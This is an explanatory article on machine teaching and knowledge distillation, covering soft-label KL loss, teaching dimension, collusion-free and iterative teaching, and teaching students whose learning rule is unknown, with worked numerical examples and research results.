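# Teaching one AI model with examples chosen by another

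## What it means for one model to teach another by examples

In machine learning, one model can teach another by supplying the examples that the other learns from. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts them. The teacher model chooses, labels or writes the examples, and the student model learns from them. A demonstration is an example that shows an input together with the teacher's answer, move or worked solution. For instance, a large image classifier can teach a smaller one by labelling photographs for it, and a language model (a model that produces text piece by piece) can teach another model when its solutions to mathematics problems become the other's training data.

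The general problem is called machine teaching. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, explain it with a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She knows the boundaries between the categories but can't put them directly into the students' minds, so she chooses rock samples to show them. She starts with a model and looks for data that will teach it, which is the reverse of ordinary machine learning. A teaching set is a set of examples chosen so that a given student will learn a given target from it. Zhu and colleagues compare it to a coded message, in which the teacher encodes the target as examples and the student's learning procedure decodes them.

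### Three ways to use a demonstration

A student can train from scratch, starting with random weights, so that nearly everything it can do at the end came from the examples. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way at Apple, using teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights.

More often, the student has already been through long general training, and the demonstrations are used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes the basic version, in which the developer keeps the questions from an existing dataset, replaces the answers with ones the teacher generates, and trains the student on the result. The teacher has to run only once per dataset, because the same answers can be used to train any number of students. Fine-tuning can be very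 quick. In the 1,000-example case discussed below, it took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

The third way is in-context learning. A language model can read demonstrations in its prompt, the text that precedes its answer, and imitate them for as long as they stay there. Its weights don't change. According to RLHF Book's *Q&A 3*, a question session from a course on training language models, the choice between training examples into the weights and leaving them in the prompt depends mostly on cost and how heavily the model will be used. Similar examples seem to work for both. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that demonstrations that made other hard tasks easier when a model read them in its prompt were also good for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a selected tenth of the dataset gave better results than using all of it on nearly every evaluation.

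A student's success is stronger evidence that the examples taught it the skill if it started with random weights, because it had no earlier ability for them to bring out. A fine-tuned or prompted student may already have had most of the skill.

### Distillation, and the loss behind it

Distillation means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to compress a group of large networks into one small network because the group took too much computation to run for many users. They observed that people tend to equate a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could be kept when the network's size or shape changes. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a quite different network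 could learn.

A classifier gives every possible answer a probability, and even the small probabilities are informative. For example, it is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A soft label is the teacher's full set of probabilities, whereas a hard label keeps only one answer.

Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph and has three answers to choose from. Two students look at the same photograph.

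| Answer | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Husky | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Cat | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Training needs a loss, a number that is lower the better the student does. For soft labels the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, weight it by the teacher's probability, and add up:

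KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ teacher(i) × ln [ teacher(i) / student(i) ]

For Student A the three terms are 0.236, 0.056 and −0.090, which sum to 0.202. For Student B they are 0.236, −0.118 and −0.035, which sum to 0.083. A student that matched the teacher exactly would score zero. Both students give "wolf" the same probability, but Student B is much closer to the teacher because it divides the remaining probability among the other answers roughly as the teacher does.

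This difference disappears if the teacher passes on only the hard label "wolf", because the loss is then −ln 0.50, or 0.693, for either student. The hard label can also change the direction of learning. Hinton and colleagues' derivation implies that each training step pushes the student's score for an answer up or down in proportion to the gap between the target probability and the student's own. With the soft label, Student A's score for "husky" rises slightly, because the student's probability is 0.20 and the target is 0.25. With the hard label it falls, because the target for everything except "wolf" is zero.

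When a teacher is nearly certain, the informative probabilities can be too small to affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that has one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. They divide all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 20, and ignoring the other digits, the probabilities become about 54% for the 2, 27% for the 3 and 19% for the 7. The order is the same, but the smaller probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from.

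In their test on handwritten digits, a small network trained normally made 146 errors, the large teacher made 67, and the small network trained on the teacher's soft labels made 74. When they removed every 3 from the student's training examples, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after a single correction to its overall tendency to answer "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits.

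Language models make such a choice at every token, the word or piece of a word that comes next, so the loss adds up one comparison per token. Many developers skip the probabilities and fine-tune the student on text the teacher has written. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, shows that this is close to the same thing, because cross-entropy, the usual loss for text, equals the KL divergence plus a quantity that depends only on the teacher, so lowering one lowers the other. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, describes sampled text as an unbiased stand-in for the full probabilities. If the teacher above gives 1,000 sampled answers, about 700 will be "wolf", 250 "husky" and 50 "cat". This works only if the answers are sampled, because a teacher that always gives its top answer would answer "wolf" every time, and the student would never see "husky".

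Access to the teacher often determines whether a student is trained on soft labels or written answers. Soft labels require the teacher's probabilities and, in practice, a student that splits text into the same tokens, while written answers require only the ability to ask the teacher questions. This is why people now also use "distillation" loosely to mean training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs of any kind, which Lambert distinguishes from the technical sense.

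### What sets it apart from its neighbours

A student model that learns from a teacher's examples can differ from the teacher in size and design. It can acquire part of what the teacher does, and whatever it acquires has to pass through the data. Copying the teacher's weights also produces a second model that can do what the teacher does, but the copy has the same size and design and gets everything at once, without learning.

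In reinforcement learning, the student learns by trying things itself and being rewarded, but it gets less feedback than a demonstration would give. In Lu's example, a student that answers "21" to an arithmetic question is told only that the answer is wrong, not whether the mistake was in the order of operations or in the sums. A demonstration gives a signal on every token, but only in situations the teacher gets into. Lu compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, and learning from demonstrations to watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a novice seldom reaches.

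On-policy distillation combines the two. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher scores each token. This still counts as teaching by examples in the sense used here, because the teacher labels the examples the student writes.

Some data, such as a random draw from a large collection, isn't selected to help the learner. A learner may do well on such data, but it needs a lot of it. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that has to find a cut-off point on a line to within a thousandth. It needs about 1,000 random examples, but only two from a teacher that knows the cut-off, one just to each side of it.

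### How common it has become

By 2026, training on other models' outputs was routine. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds some form of distillation in the recipes of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, among others. The teacher is often no bigger than the student. Several developers train separate specialists for mathematics, code and other fields, all from the same starting model, and then distil them into a single student. Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers. Lambert writes that model-written text has "largely won" over human writing for the question-and-answer data used in fine-tuning. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), found that distillation in China had moved from academic experiments into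 mainstream industrial use, and that some of it used the outputs of American rivals. US officials have objected to this practice.

In his newsletter post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert estimates that fine-tuning sets typically contain around a million prompts. He argues that they now account for a shrinking share of a model's final performance, because developers do so much reinforcement learning afterwards.

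### The test of transfer

Teaching by examples has worked if the student model improves on cases it did not see in training, and improves more than it would have from the same number of random examples. The test needs unseen cases because a student that can repeat its lessons may have memorised them. It needs the comparison with random examples because otherwise any benefit of extra training could be mistaken for the benefit of good teaching.

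In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that fits this test well. They collected 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini write a worked solution to each, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different selections of these examples. To pick the best 1,000, they filtered for quality, difficulty and variety of subjects, and dropped any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

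| Student's training | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 random demonstrations | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen demonstrations | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Gemini wrote every solution, so the difference between the first and second rows measures the effect of its unselected demonstrations, and the difference between the second and third measures the effect of choosing among them. AIME has only 30 problems, so the large differences in its scores reflect 8, 11 and 15 correct answers. On GPQA, the 95% interval for the random set runs from 12.6 points worse than the chosen set to 2.5 points better. The results point in the same direction on all three tests, but no single test provides strong evidence.

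Random selection is a stronger baseline than it sounds. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing between 500 and 10,000 fine-tuning examples for a target task. Random subsets often matched or beat popular methods, especially at the larger sizes. In some settings, even the best method did not improve on the model before fine-tuning. Nayak and colleagues note that papers in this field often omit that comparison.

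When the teacher only labels examples that it did not choose, the fair comparison keeps the inputs fixed and changes the labels. Hinton and colleagues did this with speech recognition. A network trained on 3% of their data reached 44.5% accuracy with hard labels and 57.0% with a teacher's soft labels. The same network trained on all the data with hard labels reached 58.9%. The teacher had trained on the full set, so the probabilities in its soft labels carried over much of what the network would have learned from the missing 97%.

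### Whether the teacher knows, whether the student can learn it, and whether it should

Teaching by examples can fail because the teacher has nothing to add or because the student can't learn from the examples. Even when the student learns what it was taught, the teaching can still be a mistake. Discussions of distillation often don't distinguish these cases.

A teacher "knows" something if its outputs on the relevant inputs are right, but that does not guarantee that it has anything to add. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a large teacher and a small student on the same instruction data. With 10,000 examples, distillation beat plain fine-tuning by up to 5 points. With all 939,000, the students' average scores were 51.5 with distillation and 51.6 without it, although the teacher itself scored 66.4. When they used a stronger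 teacher with broader training, the same student gained about 4 points. The student still had room to improve, but it needed a teacher whose answers contained something the data did not.

Busbridge and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which improving the teacher helped the student for a while and then made it worse. The KL divergence between the two kept growing, which means the student matched the teacher less closely as the teacher improved. They call this the capacity gap and trace it to how much each model can learn, which depends only partly on size. Lambert reports that open projects have similarly struggled to switch to the strongest available teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected.

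The loss measures only how closely the student agrees with the teacher, not whether the student should learn what is taught. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, which must label each example as its target model would, from a lying one, which may give any example any label. Their example of a hostile teacher is a spammer who sends specially designed emails to a self-adjusting filter until it lets certain spam through. That teaching could be a complete success if judged only by whether the lesson transferred. An honest teacher can also pass on errors if its target model is wrong, because it labels every example as that model would.

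## How few examples can be enough

Machine teaching theorists look for the smallest set of examples that will teach a given student a given target. They simplify both the student and the target so that they can prove their results. The target is a concept, meaning a rule that answers yes or no for every item in some collection. The student starts with a concept class, the full list of rules it treats as possible. An example is an item together with the right answer, and a concept is consistent with a set of examples if it gives the right answer on every one.

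A teaching set, in this strict sense, is a set of examples with which only the target is consistent. Every other concept in the class gets at least one of them wrong, so a student that respects its examples has only one rule left. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, take the smallest teaching set for each concept and call the size of the largest of these the teaching dimension of the class:

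TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of ( min over teaching sets T for c of |T| )

Here |T| is the number of examples in T. The teaching dimension is a worst-case number. A class with a teaching dimension of five may contain many concepts that a single example can teach, but at least one needs five.

### From a thousand examples to two

Zhu and colleagues describe a case where the items are numbers between 0 and 1, and the target is a rule that labels a number yes if it is at or above some cut-off and no if it is below. If the cut-off is 0.4137 and the student has to locate it to within 0.001, two chosen examples are as useful as about 1,000 random ones.

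A student given random examples can only place the cut somewhere between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" among them. The average spacing among n random numbers is 1/n, which is where the figure of 1,000 comes from. Most of the examples are wasted, because a "yes" at 0.9 adds nothing once the student has a "yes" at 0.5.

In active learning, the student chooses its own questions. It can ask about the midpoint of the gap each time, which halves the gap. Ten questions are enough, because halving the gap ten times divides it by 1,024.

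A teacher can show the student where the cut is to within a thousandth by giving two examples, a "no" at 0.4132 and a "yes" at 0.4142. The teacher's advantage grows with the precision required. To find the cut to within a billionth, the student would need about a billion random examples or 30 questions, but still only two examples from a teacher, because the teacher already knows where the cut is and the student doesn't have to search for it.

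No finite set of examples can fix the exact position of a cut on a continuous line, so teaching it is only approximate. With 1,000 separate items in a row, the two items next to the cut fix its position exactly, so the teaching dimension is two.

Zhu and colleagues also find that two examples can teach a flat boundary in a space with any number of dimensions. Their student is a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The teacher puts one example on each side of the intended boundary, so that the boundary crosses the midpoint of the line between them at a right angle. This works only because the student chooses its boundary that way, since a different student could fit both examples with a tilted one. The two examples for the cut-off work for any student that classifies its examples correctly.

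For other targets, the number grows with the complexity of the rule. Suppose items have n yes-or-no features and the target requires particular values for r of them. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the teaching dimension as the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1. The teacher first shows two positive examples that match on the r required features and differ on all the others, which proves that the others don't matter. The teacher then shows r negative examples, each breaking a different one of the r requirements and meeting the rest, which proves that every requirement is needed. A rule with three requirements among 20 features therefore takes five examples.

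### When one target needs every item

Suppose a factory has made 1,000 parts and at most one is defective. If part 3 is defective, the teacher needs only one example, "part 3 is defective". If none is defective, the teacher has to label all 1,000, because each example of a sound part rules out only one possibility. After 999 such examples, the last part could still be defective. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) uses an abstract version of this problem to show how many examples the classical definition can require.

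A teacher needs at most one example to rule out each rival concept, so the teaching dimension is at most the number of concepts minus one. This class, with 1,001 concepts and a teaching dimension of 1,000, reaches that limit. The difficulty comes from a single concept, the one in which no part is defective. If the student knew that exactly one part was defective, the teaching dimension would fall to one. Goldman and Kearns prove that every class that reaches the limit contains a concept whose removal leaves a class in which each target can be taught with one example.

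The same class is easy to learn approximately from random examples. A student that guesses every part is sound will be wrong about at most one. The standard measure of how hard a class is to learn this way is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest group of items that the class can label in every possible way. It is one here, because no concept in the class labels two parts defective.

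A class can also be hard to learn from random examples but easy to teach. Goldman and Kearns build a class in which each concept has one item that only it labels "yes", plus a few shared items whose labels give the concept's number in binary. With 1,024 concepts there are ten binary items, and the concepts label them in every possible way, so the VC dimension is ten. A teacher needs only one example, the concept's own item.

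Even some ordinary classes are hard to teach. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) shows that the teaching dimension is exponential for fairly short logical formulas that combine conditions using only "and" and "or".

### The teacher's problem

Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's task as one optimization inside another. Let θ* be the target model's weights, D the teaching set, and θ̂ the weights the student ends up with.

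Teacher: choose D to minimise ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η|D|

Student: θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖², summing over the examples (x, y) in D

The student's line is ordinary training on the loss ℓ, with a λ term that penalises large weights. The teacher's line has two parts, the distance between what the student learned and what it should have learned, and a penalty η for every example used. The teacher controls only D, so choosing D well requires knowing how the student's training turns D into θ̂.

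Suppose a student has to learn the line y = θx, where the correct slope θ is 1. The student minimises squared error plus a penalty λθ², so a single example (x, y) gives it the slope xy / (x² + λ). With no penalty, the example (1, 1) gives the correct slope. With λ = 1, the same example gives a slope of 0.5, because the penalty pulls the estimate towards zero. The teacher can compensate by choosing the example (1, 2), which gives a slope of exactly 1.

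The label in the example (1, 2) is false, since the correct line passes through (1, 1). A teacher restricted to true labels could use (100, 100), which teaches a slope of about 0.9999. Either way, the teacher needs to know λ. If λ were 2 instead of 1, the example (1, 2) would teach a slope of two-thirds. A teacher who doesn't know the student's learning rule therefore needs a different approach.

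The general version replaces the distance with any measure of how poorly the student does, such as its test error, and the number of examples with any measure of the teacher's effort. The teacher can also fix one and optimise the other. Choosing the best 1,000 demonstrations from a pool of 59,000, as Muennighoff and colleagues did, fits the version that fixes the effort. The teaching dimension fits the version that requires perfect success with the least effort, for a student that keeps every concept consistent with its examples. An attacker who plants harmful training data is solving the same problem with a different target.

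A tiny teaching set can exist without the teacher having any practical way to find it. There are more than 10^2,000 ways to pick 1,000 demonstrations from 59,000, and measuring exactly how good one set is requires training the student on it. The search is hard even without the training. Each example rules out some rivals, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Goldman and Kearns show that this is equivalent to set cover, which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Servedio finds that the teacher's computation is NP-hard even for a natural class, the regions where two half-spaces overlap.

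### Choosing the next example as the student learns

So far the teacher has given the student a whole set of examples at once, and the student has gone straight to the answer. Neural networks instead learn in small steps. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, each example or small group of examples moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Two perfect examples won't bring a neural network to its target in two steps, and the best next example depends on the network's current weights.

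Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, study a teacher that can see the student's weights w after every step. If s is the step size, one step changes the squared distance to the target w* like this:

new distance² = old distance² + s² × difficulty − 2s × usefulness

The difficulty of an example is the squared length of its gradient, the vector of rates at which the loss on that example changes with each weight. Its usefulness is the inner product of that gradient with w − w*, which is large when the correction points towards the target. The teacher picks the example that leaves the smallest distance to the target.

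For example, a student model might have a single weight, currently 0, with a target value of 1. Its step size is 0.1, its loss is half the squared error, and the correct answer to every item x is x.

| Item shown | s² × difficulty | 2s × usefulness | Weight after the step | Distance² after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.80 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 5.00 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

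Item 1 barely moves the student. Item 3 takes it almost all the way to the target. Item 5 is the most useful of the three, but its difficulty outweighs its usefulness and moves the student past the target, leaving it further away than it began.

Liu and colleagues show that this trade-off tends to produce a curriculum. Early on, when gradients are large, the teacher does best to avoid difficult examples. Near the target, gradients are small and usefulness matters more, so the teacher often chooses hard examples. This order follows from the formula and doesn't have to be specified separately.

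They also prove that, under certain conditions on the loss and the items, this teacher is never slower than one that picks examples at random. The gain can be exponential if the teacher can construct its own examples. Each example then removes at least a fixed share of the remaining error, so cutting the error a thousandfold takes only about three times as many examples as cutting it tenfold. The teacher needs access to the student's loss, step size and current weights, and must use the same internal description of the items. The minimum number of examples also depends on the training algorithm as well as the model.

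### Ruling out prearranged codes

The teacher and student can reduce all these numbers to one by agreeing on a code in advance. They number the concepts and the items, and agree that showing item 57 means "the target is concept 57". One example is then enough to teach any concept, and its label doesn't matter. Zhu and colleagues point out that this would give a teaching dimension of one to every class whose concepts and items can be put in a numbered list. The student would only be looking up an answer it already had, and the teaching dimension would give no information about the class.

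Goldman and Kearns rule this out by requiring a teaching set to work for every student that is consistent with its examples, including students that don't know the code. But the requirement also rules out reasonable inferences. In the factory case, a student that could count on a helpful teacher would need only one example of a sound part, because the teacher would have shown a defective part if there were one. In *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) use a case like this to argue that the classical teaching dimension doesn't capture what a teacher and student can achieve by cooperating.

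Goldman and Mathias proposed a different rule in 1996, which most later work has adopted. The teacher's examples must have true labels, and a student that identifies the target from the teaching set must still do so when any number of further true examples are added.

Most codes fail this test. Suppose that, in the factory, "part 50 is sound" is the agreed signal that part 3 is defective, and "part 90 is sound" is the signal that part 7 is. If the student receives both examples, it can't tell which part is defective, because both examples are true in either case. The inference drawn from a helpful teacher's examples still holds, because more sound parts only support the conclusion that all of them are sound.

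The rule was made for sets, in which order carries no information, but the order of a sequence could also carry a message. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) proposes a definition for sequences and notes that researchers understand collusion much less well in sequences than in sets. This matters for iterative teaching, which works by choosing a sequence of examples.

### Smaller teaching sets without a code

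Recursive teaching, which Zilles and colleagues introduced, sorts the concepts in a class into layers, starting with the easiest to teach. After each layer is removed, the teaching set for a remaining concept has to rule out only the others that remain. In the factory, the 1,000 concepts with a defective part form the first layer, and each needs one example. Only "none is defective" is left, so it needs no examples. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) gives a recursive teaching dimension of one for the abstract version of this class. The teacher and student don't need to agree on an order beforehand, because each can work out the layers from the class.

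In preference-based teaching, the teacher and student share a ranking of the possible concepts. The student picks the highest-ranked concept that is consistent with its examples, so the teacher has to rule out only the concepts ranked above the target. This method passes Goldman and Mathias's test because additional correctly labelled examples can rule out other concepts but never the target.

If the student's ranking puts narrower rules first, two examples are enough to teach any rule that requires particular features, however many features and requirements there are, instead of the five in the earlier case. Zilles and colleagues give the examples 0100 and 0111, both positive. Most people would guess that the rule is "the first digit is 0 and the second is 1", because a helpful teacher would have varied those digits too if they didn't matter. With this ranking, the student no longer needs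 negative examples to prove that each requirement is necessary.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues call a set of lessons non-clashing if no two concepts are each consistent with the other's teaching set. They prove that a student can learn from a set of lessons, and pass Goldman and Mathias's test, exactly when the lessons are non-clashing. The no-clash teaching dimension is therefore the smallest number of examples that any method can reach under that test.

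Their example has four items in a circle, numbered 1 to 4, and the target is a pair of neighbours. No single example leaves only one pair, so the classical number is two. No-clash teaching needs only one. The teacher shows 1 for the pair {1, 2}, 2 for {2, 3}, 3 for {3, 4} and 4 for {4, 1}. Item 1 also belongs to {4, 1}, but the lesson for that pair is item 4, which is not in {1, 2}, so the two lessons don't clash. No ranking could achieve this, because {1, 2} would have to rank above {4, 1}, {4, 1} above {3, 4}, {3, 4} above {2, 3}, and {2, 3} above {1, 2}.

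| Concept class | Any consistent student | Shared ranking | No clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one defective part among 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbouring pairs in a circle of four | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Every possible labelling of 20 items | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The circle still looks a little like a code because the student has to know that the teacher always shows the first member of a pair in clockwise order, which the item itself doesn't reveal. Goldman and Mathias's rule excludes only arrangements that extra information would disrupt, so it allows this one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general definition of collusion, so their result is the limit under this rule, but not necessarily under other reasonable ones.

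If the 20 labels follow no pattern, as in the last row of the table, even the best collusion-free teacher needs ten examples. One can't be enough, because there are over a million possible labellings and only 40 different labelled examples. Two examples can teach a cut-off because the student already has most of the information it needs: it treats everything except cut-offs as impossible.

These later definitions also bring teaching closer to ordinary learning. Under the classical definition, a class with a VC dimension of one could need 1,000 examples. For recursive and no-clash teaching, a result from 2017 limits the number to roughly 39 times the square of the VC dimension. That limit is still loose, at about 3,900 examples for a VC dimension of ten. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found no class whose no-clash number was larger than its VC dimension. Whether one exists was still open in October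 2026, when *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) ruled it out for a family of classes built from networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. Two examples are always enough for the classes in that family.

A related result concerns a teacher that can choose examples only from a given dataset. In sample compression, one side keeps a few examples from a labelled dataset, and the other has to recover every label in the dataset from them. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of examples kept need grow only slightly faster than the square of the VC dimension, however large the dataset is. The best previous limit for classes in general was exponential. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof autonomously. The method also needs a few extra bits of information.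 The theorem limits the number of examples and extra bits, but not the computation needed to find them.

The number of examples needed also depends on what the student has to achieve. In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) study students that see valid strings from an unknown language and have to produce new ones. Here a language is an infinite set of strings, and the student knows a list of possible languages. One well-chosen example is enough if the student only has to produce valid strings from then on. If it also has to settle on a fixed set of outputs, or to establish from the examples that its outputs are valid, it may need more, and they show that the difference can be arbitrarily large.

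### What the small numbers assume

Two examples are enough only if the teacher's own cut is correct. If the teacher wrongly places the cut at 0.52, its two examples will teach the student to place it within 0.001 of 0.52. A thousand random examples with correct labels would have made the student more accurate.

The teacher also relies on information about how the student learns. For the cut-off, it is enough that the student considers only cut-offs and classifies its examples correctly. The flat boundary required a student that places the boundary far from both examples. The teacher needed the value of λ for the sloping line, and the student's weights at every step for iterative teaching. The later definitions also assume that the student interprets the examples as coming from a teacher that follows a particular method.

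Finally, the teacher and student describe the items in the same way. Two examples a thousandth apart can locate a cut only if the student orders the items as the teacher does. If the student orders them differently, two examples that are neighbours for the teacher may be far apart for the student, with hundreds of undecided items between them.

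## What teacher and student must know about each other

The teachers in the last section knew a good deal about their students, but the teacher of a real model may know only that the student is a neural network. A student can also learn more from an example if it knows why the teacher chose it.

Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Teaching a black-box learner* that, in the worst case, a teacher must label every item if it doesn't know the student's concept class and has to choose all its examples in advance.

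A small version of the proof uses six items: (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and the same three with minus signs. The positive items should be labeled "yes" and the negative ones "no". The student uses the number in only one of the three positions and compares it with a cut-off. If the teacher knows that the student uses the second position, it needs only (2, 1, 3) and (−2, −1, −3), the items closest to zero in that position. If it doesn't know the position, it can't leave out any item. Without (2, 1, 3), for example, the remaining positive items have 2 and 3 in the second position, so a student using that position could set its cut-off at 1.5 and get (2, 1, 3) wrong. The same argument applies to every other item. With 500 positions there are 1,000 items, and the teacher has to label them all, although two would be enough if it knew the position.

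Choosing examples near the boundary doesn't help, because the pair of items nearest the boundary changes with the boundary's position. The problem can also arise when teacher and student describe the items in the same way. Suppose the factory from the last section keeps its 1,000 parts on 100 shelves, ten to a shelf, and the student already knows that any defective part must be on one particular shelf. If no part is defective, the teacher needs ten examples if it knows which shelf that is, and 1,000 if it doesn't.

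### Quizzing the student

A teacher does much better if it can test the student between examples. In Dasgupta and colleagues' procedure, the student gives the teacher its current classifier after each round of examples. The teacher finds the classifier's mistakes by running it on every item, without looking inside it.

The teacher then has to decide which mistakes to correct. Every item starts with the same small weight and a random threshold. When the student gets a group of items wrong, the teacher doubles their weights until the weights add up to at least one, and it teaches any item whose weight passes its threshold. An item that the student gets wrong under several rules is therefore likely to become an example, which makes sense because that one example rules out all of those rules.

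If t examples would be enough for a teacher that knew the student's class, this teacher needs on average at most

(1 + t × log₂(2m)) × ln(N/δ)

examples, where m is the number of items, N is an upper limit on the number of rules the student considers, and δ is the accepted chance that the procedure overruns its guaranteed number of rounds. For the student that looks at one unknown position, with 1,000 items and δ at 10%, the limit is about 210 examples. With a million items it is about 690.

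In practice, the saving varies a great deal. For a dataset of 4,000 points in two moon-shaped groups, Dasgupta and colleagues needed 19 examples, in five batches, to bring a support vector machine within a percentage point of the accuracy it reached with all 4,000. They needed 4,445 examples for a dataset of 60,000 images of handwritten digits.

The teacher can use a simpler method if the student can report whether the examples so far settle the answer for an item. The teacher goes through the items in random order and teaches only those that are still unsettled. For a cut-off in the middle of 1,000 items, this takes about 14 examples, because each example narrows the gap around the cut-off and later items rarely fall inside it.

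These methods reduce the number of examples, but not the number of quiz questions. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher with no knowledge of the student's class has to test or teach every item, because the student's rule might be wrong about just one. Answering thousands of questions is easy for a model but not for a person. The teacher also needs the correct answer to every question.

### Which mistakes about the student do the most harm

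Most teachers have only imprecise knowledge of their students. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) worked out how much different errors in that knowledge affect teaching.

In one theory of teaching, the student gives each rule a starting score equal to the probability it assigns to that rule before any teaching. Whenever an example contradicts a rule, the student multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is its learning rate. It then picks a rule at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores. If η is 1, one contradiction eliminates a rule, as in the classical theory. If η is 0.5, each contradiction halves the score. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that it calculates will bring the student's expected error down to a target ε.

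Suppose the teacher misjudges the starting probabilities. Its estimate for each rule may be too low by a fraction of up to δ₁ or too high by a fraction of up to δ₂. The student's error is then at most

ε(1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

If the target error is 0.1% and the teacher's estimates are off by up to half in either direction, the student's error is at most 0.3%. The increase is limited because each example multiplies the true score and the teacher's estimate by the same factor, so the initial mistake never grows.

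The effect of a mistake about the learning rate, η, grows with each example. Suppose a student starts with 1,001 equally likely rules, and each example contradicts all 1,000 wrong ones. If the teacher's estimate of η is 0.9, it calculates that each example cuts the wrong rules' scores to a tenth. It stops after six examples, when their combined score should be a thousandth of the correct rule's. If η is really 0.5, reaching that ratio takes 20 examples. After six, the wrong rules' combined score is still almost 16 times the correct rule's, and the student picks a wrong rule 94% of the time.

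Devidze and colleagues prove that even an arbitrarily small mistake about the student's learning rate can leave the student with an error of at least one half in some teaching problems. A teacher that underestimates the rate may instead give far too many examples. In their experiments, stopping at the wrong time did much more harm than choosing the wrong examples. They therefore suggest that the teacher measure the student's actual progress and stop when the student has learned enough.

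The teacher may also have a mistaken feature map, meaning that it places items at slightly different positions from the student. Devidze and colleagues show that teaching can still work under several conditions. The teacher's position for each item must be within a distance d of the student's, and its estimate of each rule's error must be within g of the true value. Some rule must fit the teacher's version of the data perfectly. The problem must also be smooth, so that moving the examples by d changes any rule's answers on at most λd of them. Finally, η must be below 1, so that a single contradiction can't eliminate a rule. The student's error is then at most

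(ε × Q_max + g) / (Q* × (1 − η)^(λd))

where Q* is the starting probability of the rule being taught and Q_max is the largest starting probability of any rule.

This guarantee is weak when there are many rules. With 67 equally likely rules, misjudging their errors by one percentage point raises the limit above 67%. Experiments are therefore the main way to find out whether teaching still works when the feature map is wrong.

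Devidze and colleagues ran an experiment with 160 images of moths and butterflies and a simulated student that considered 67 rules. The student had a learning rate of 0.5, and the target error was 0.1%. Teaching still worked when the teacher misjudged the student's starting probabilities by up to 80%, when it had labels for only half the images, and when the researchers added noise to its feature map. It failed when the teacher misjudged the learning rate. Overestimates left the student with a high error, and underestimates produced very large teaching sets. The noise moved each image a limited distance in a random direction, which is a milder mismatch than a teacher and student disagreeing about which things are similar. The next section covers experiments on that kind of disagreement.

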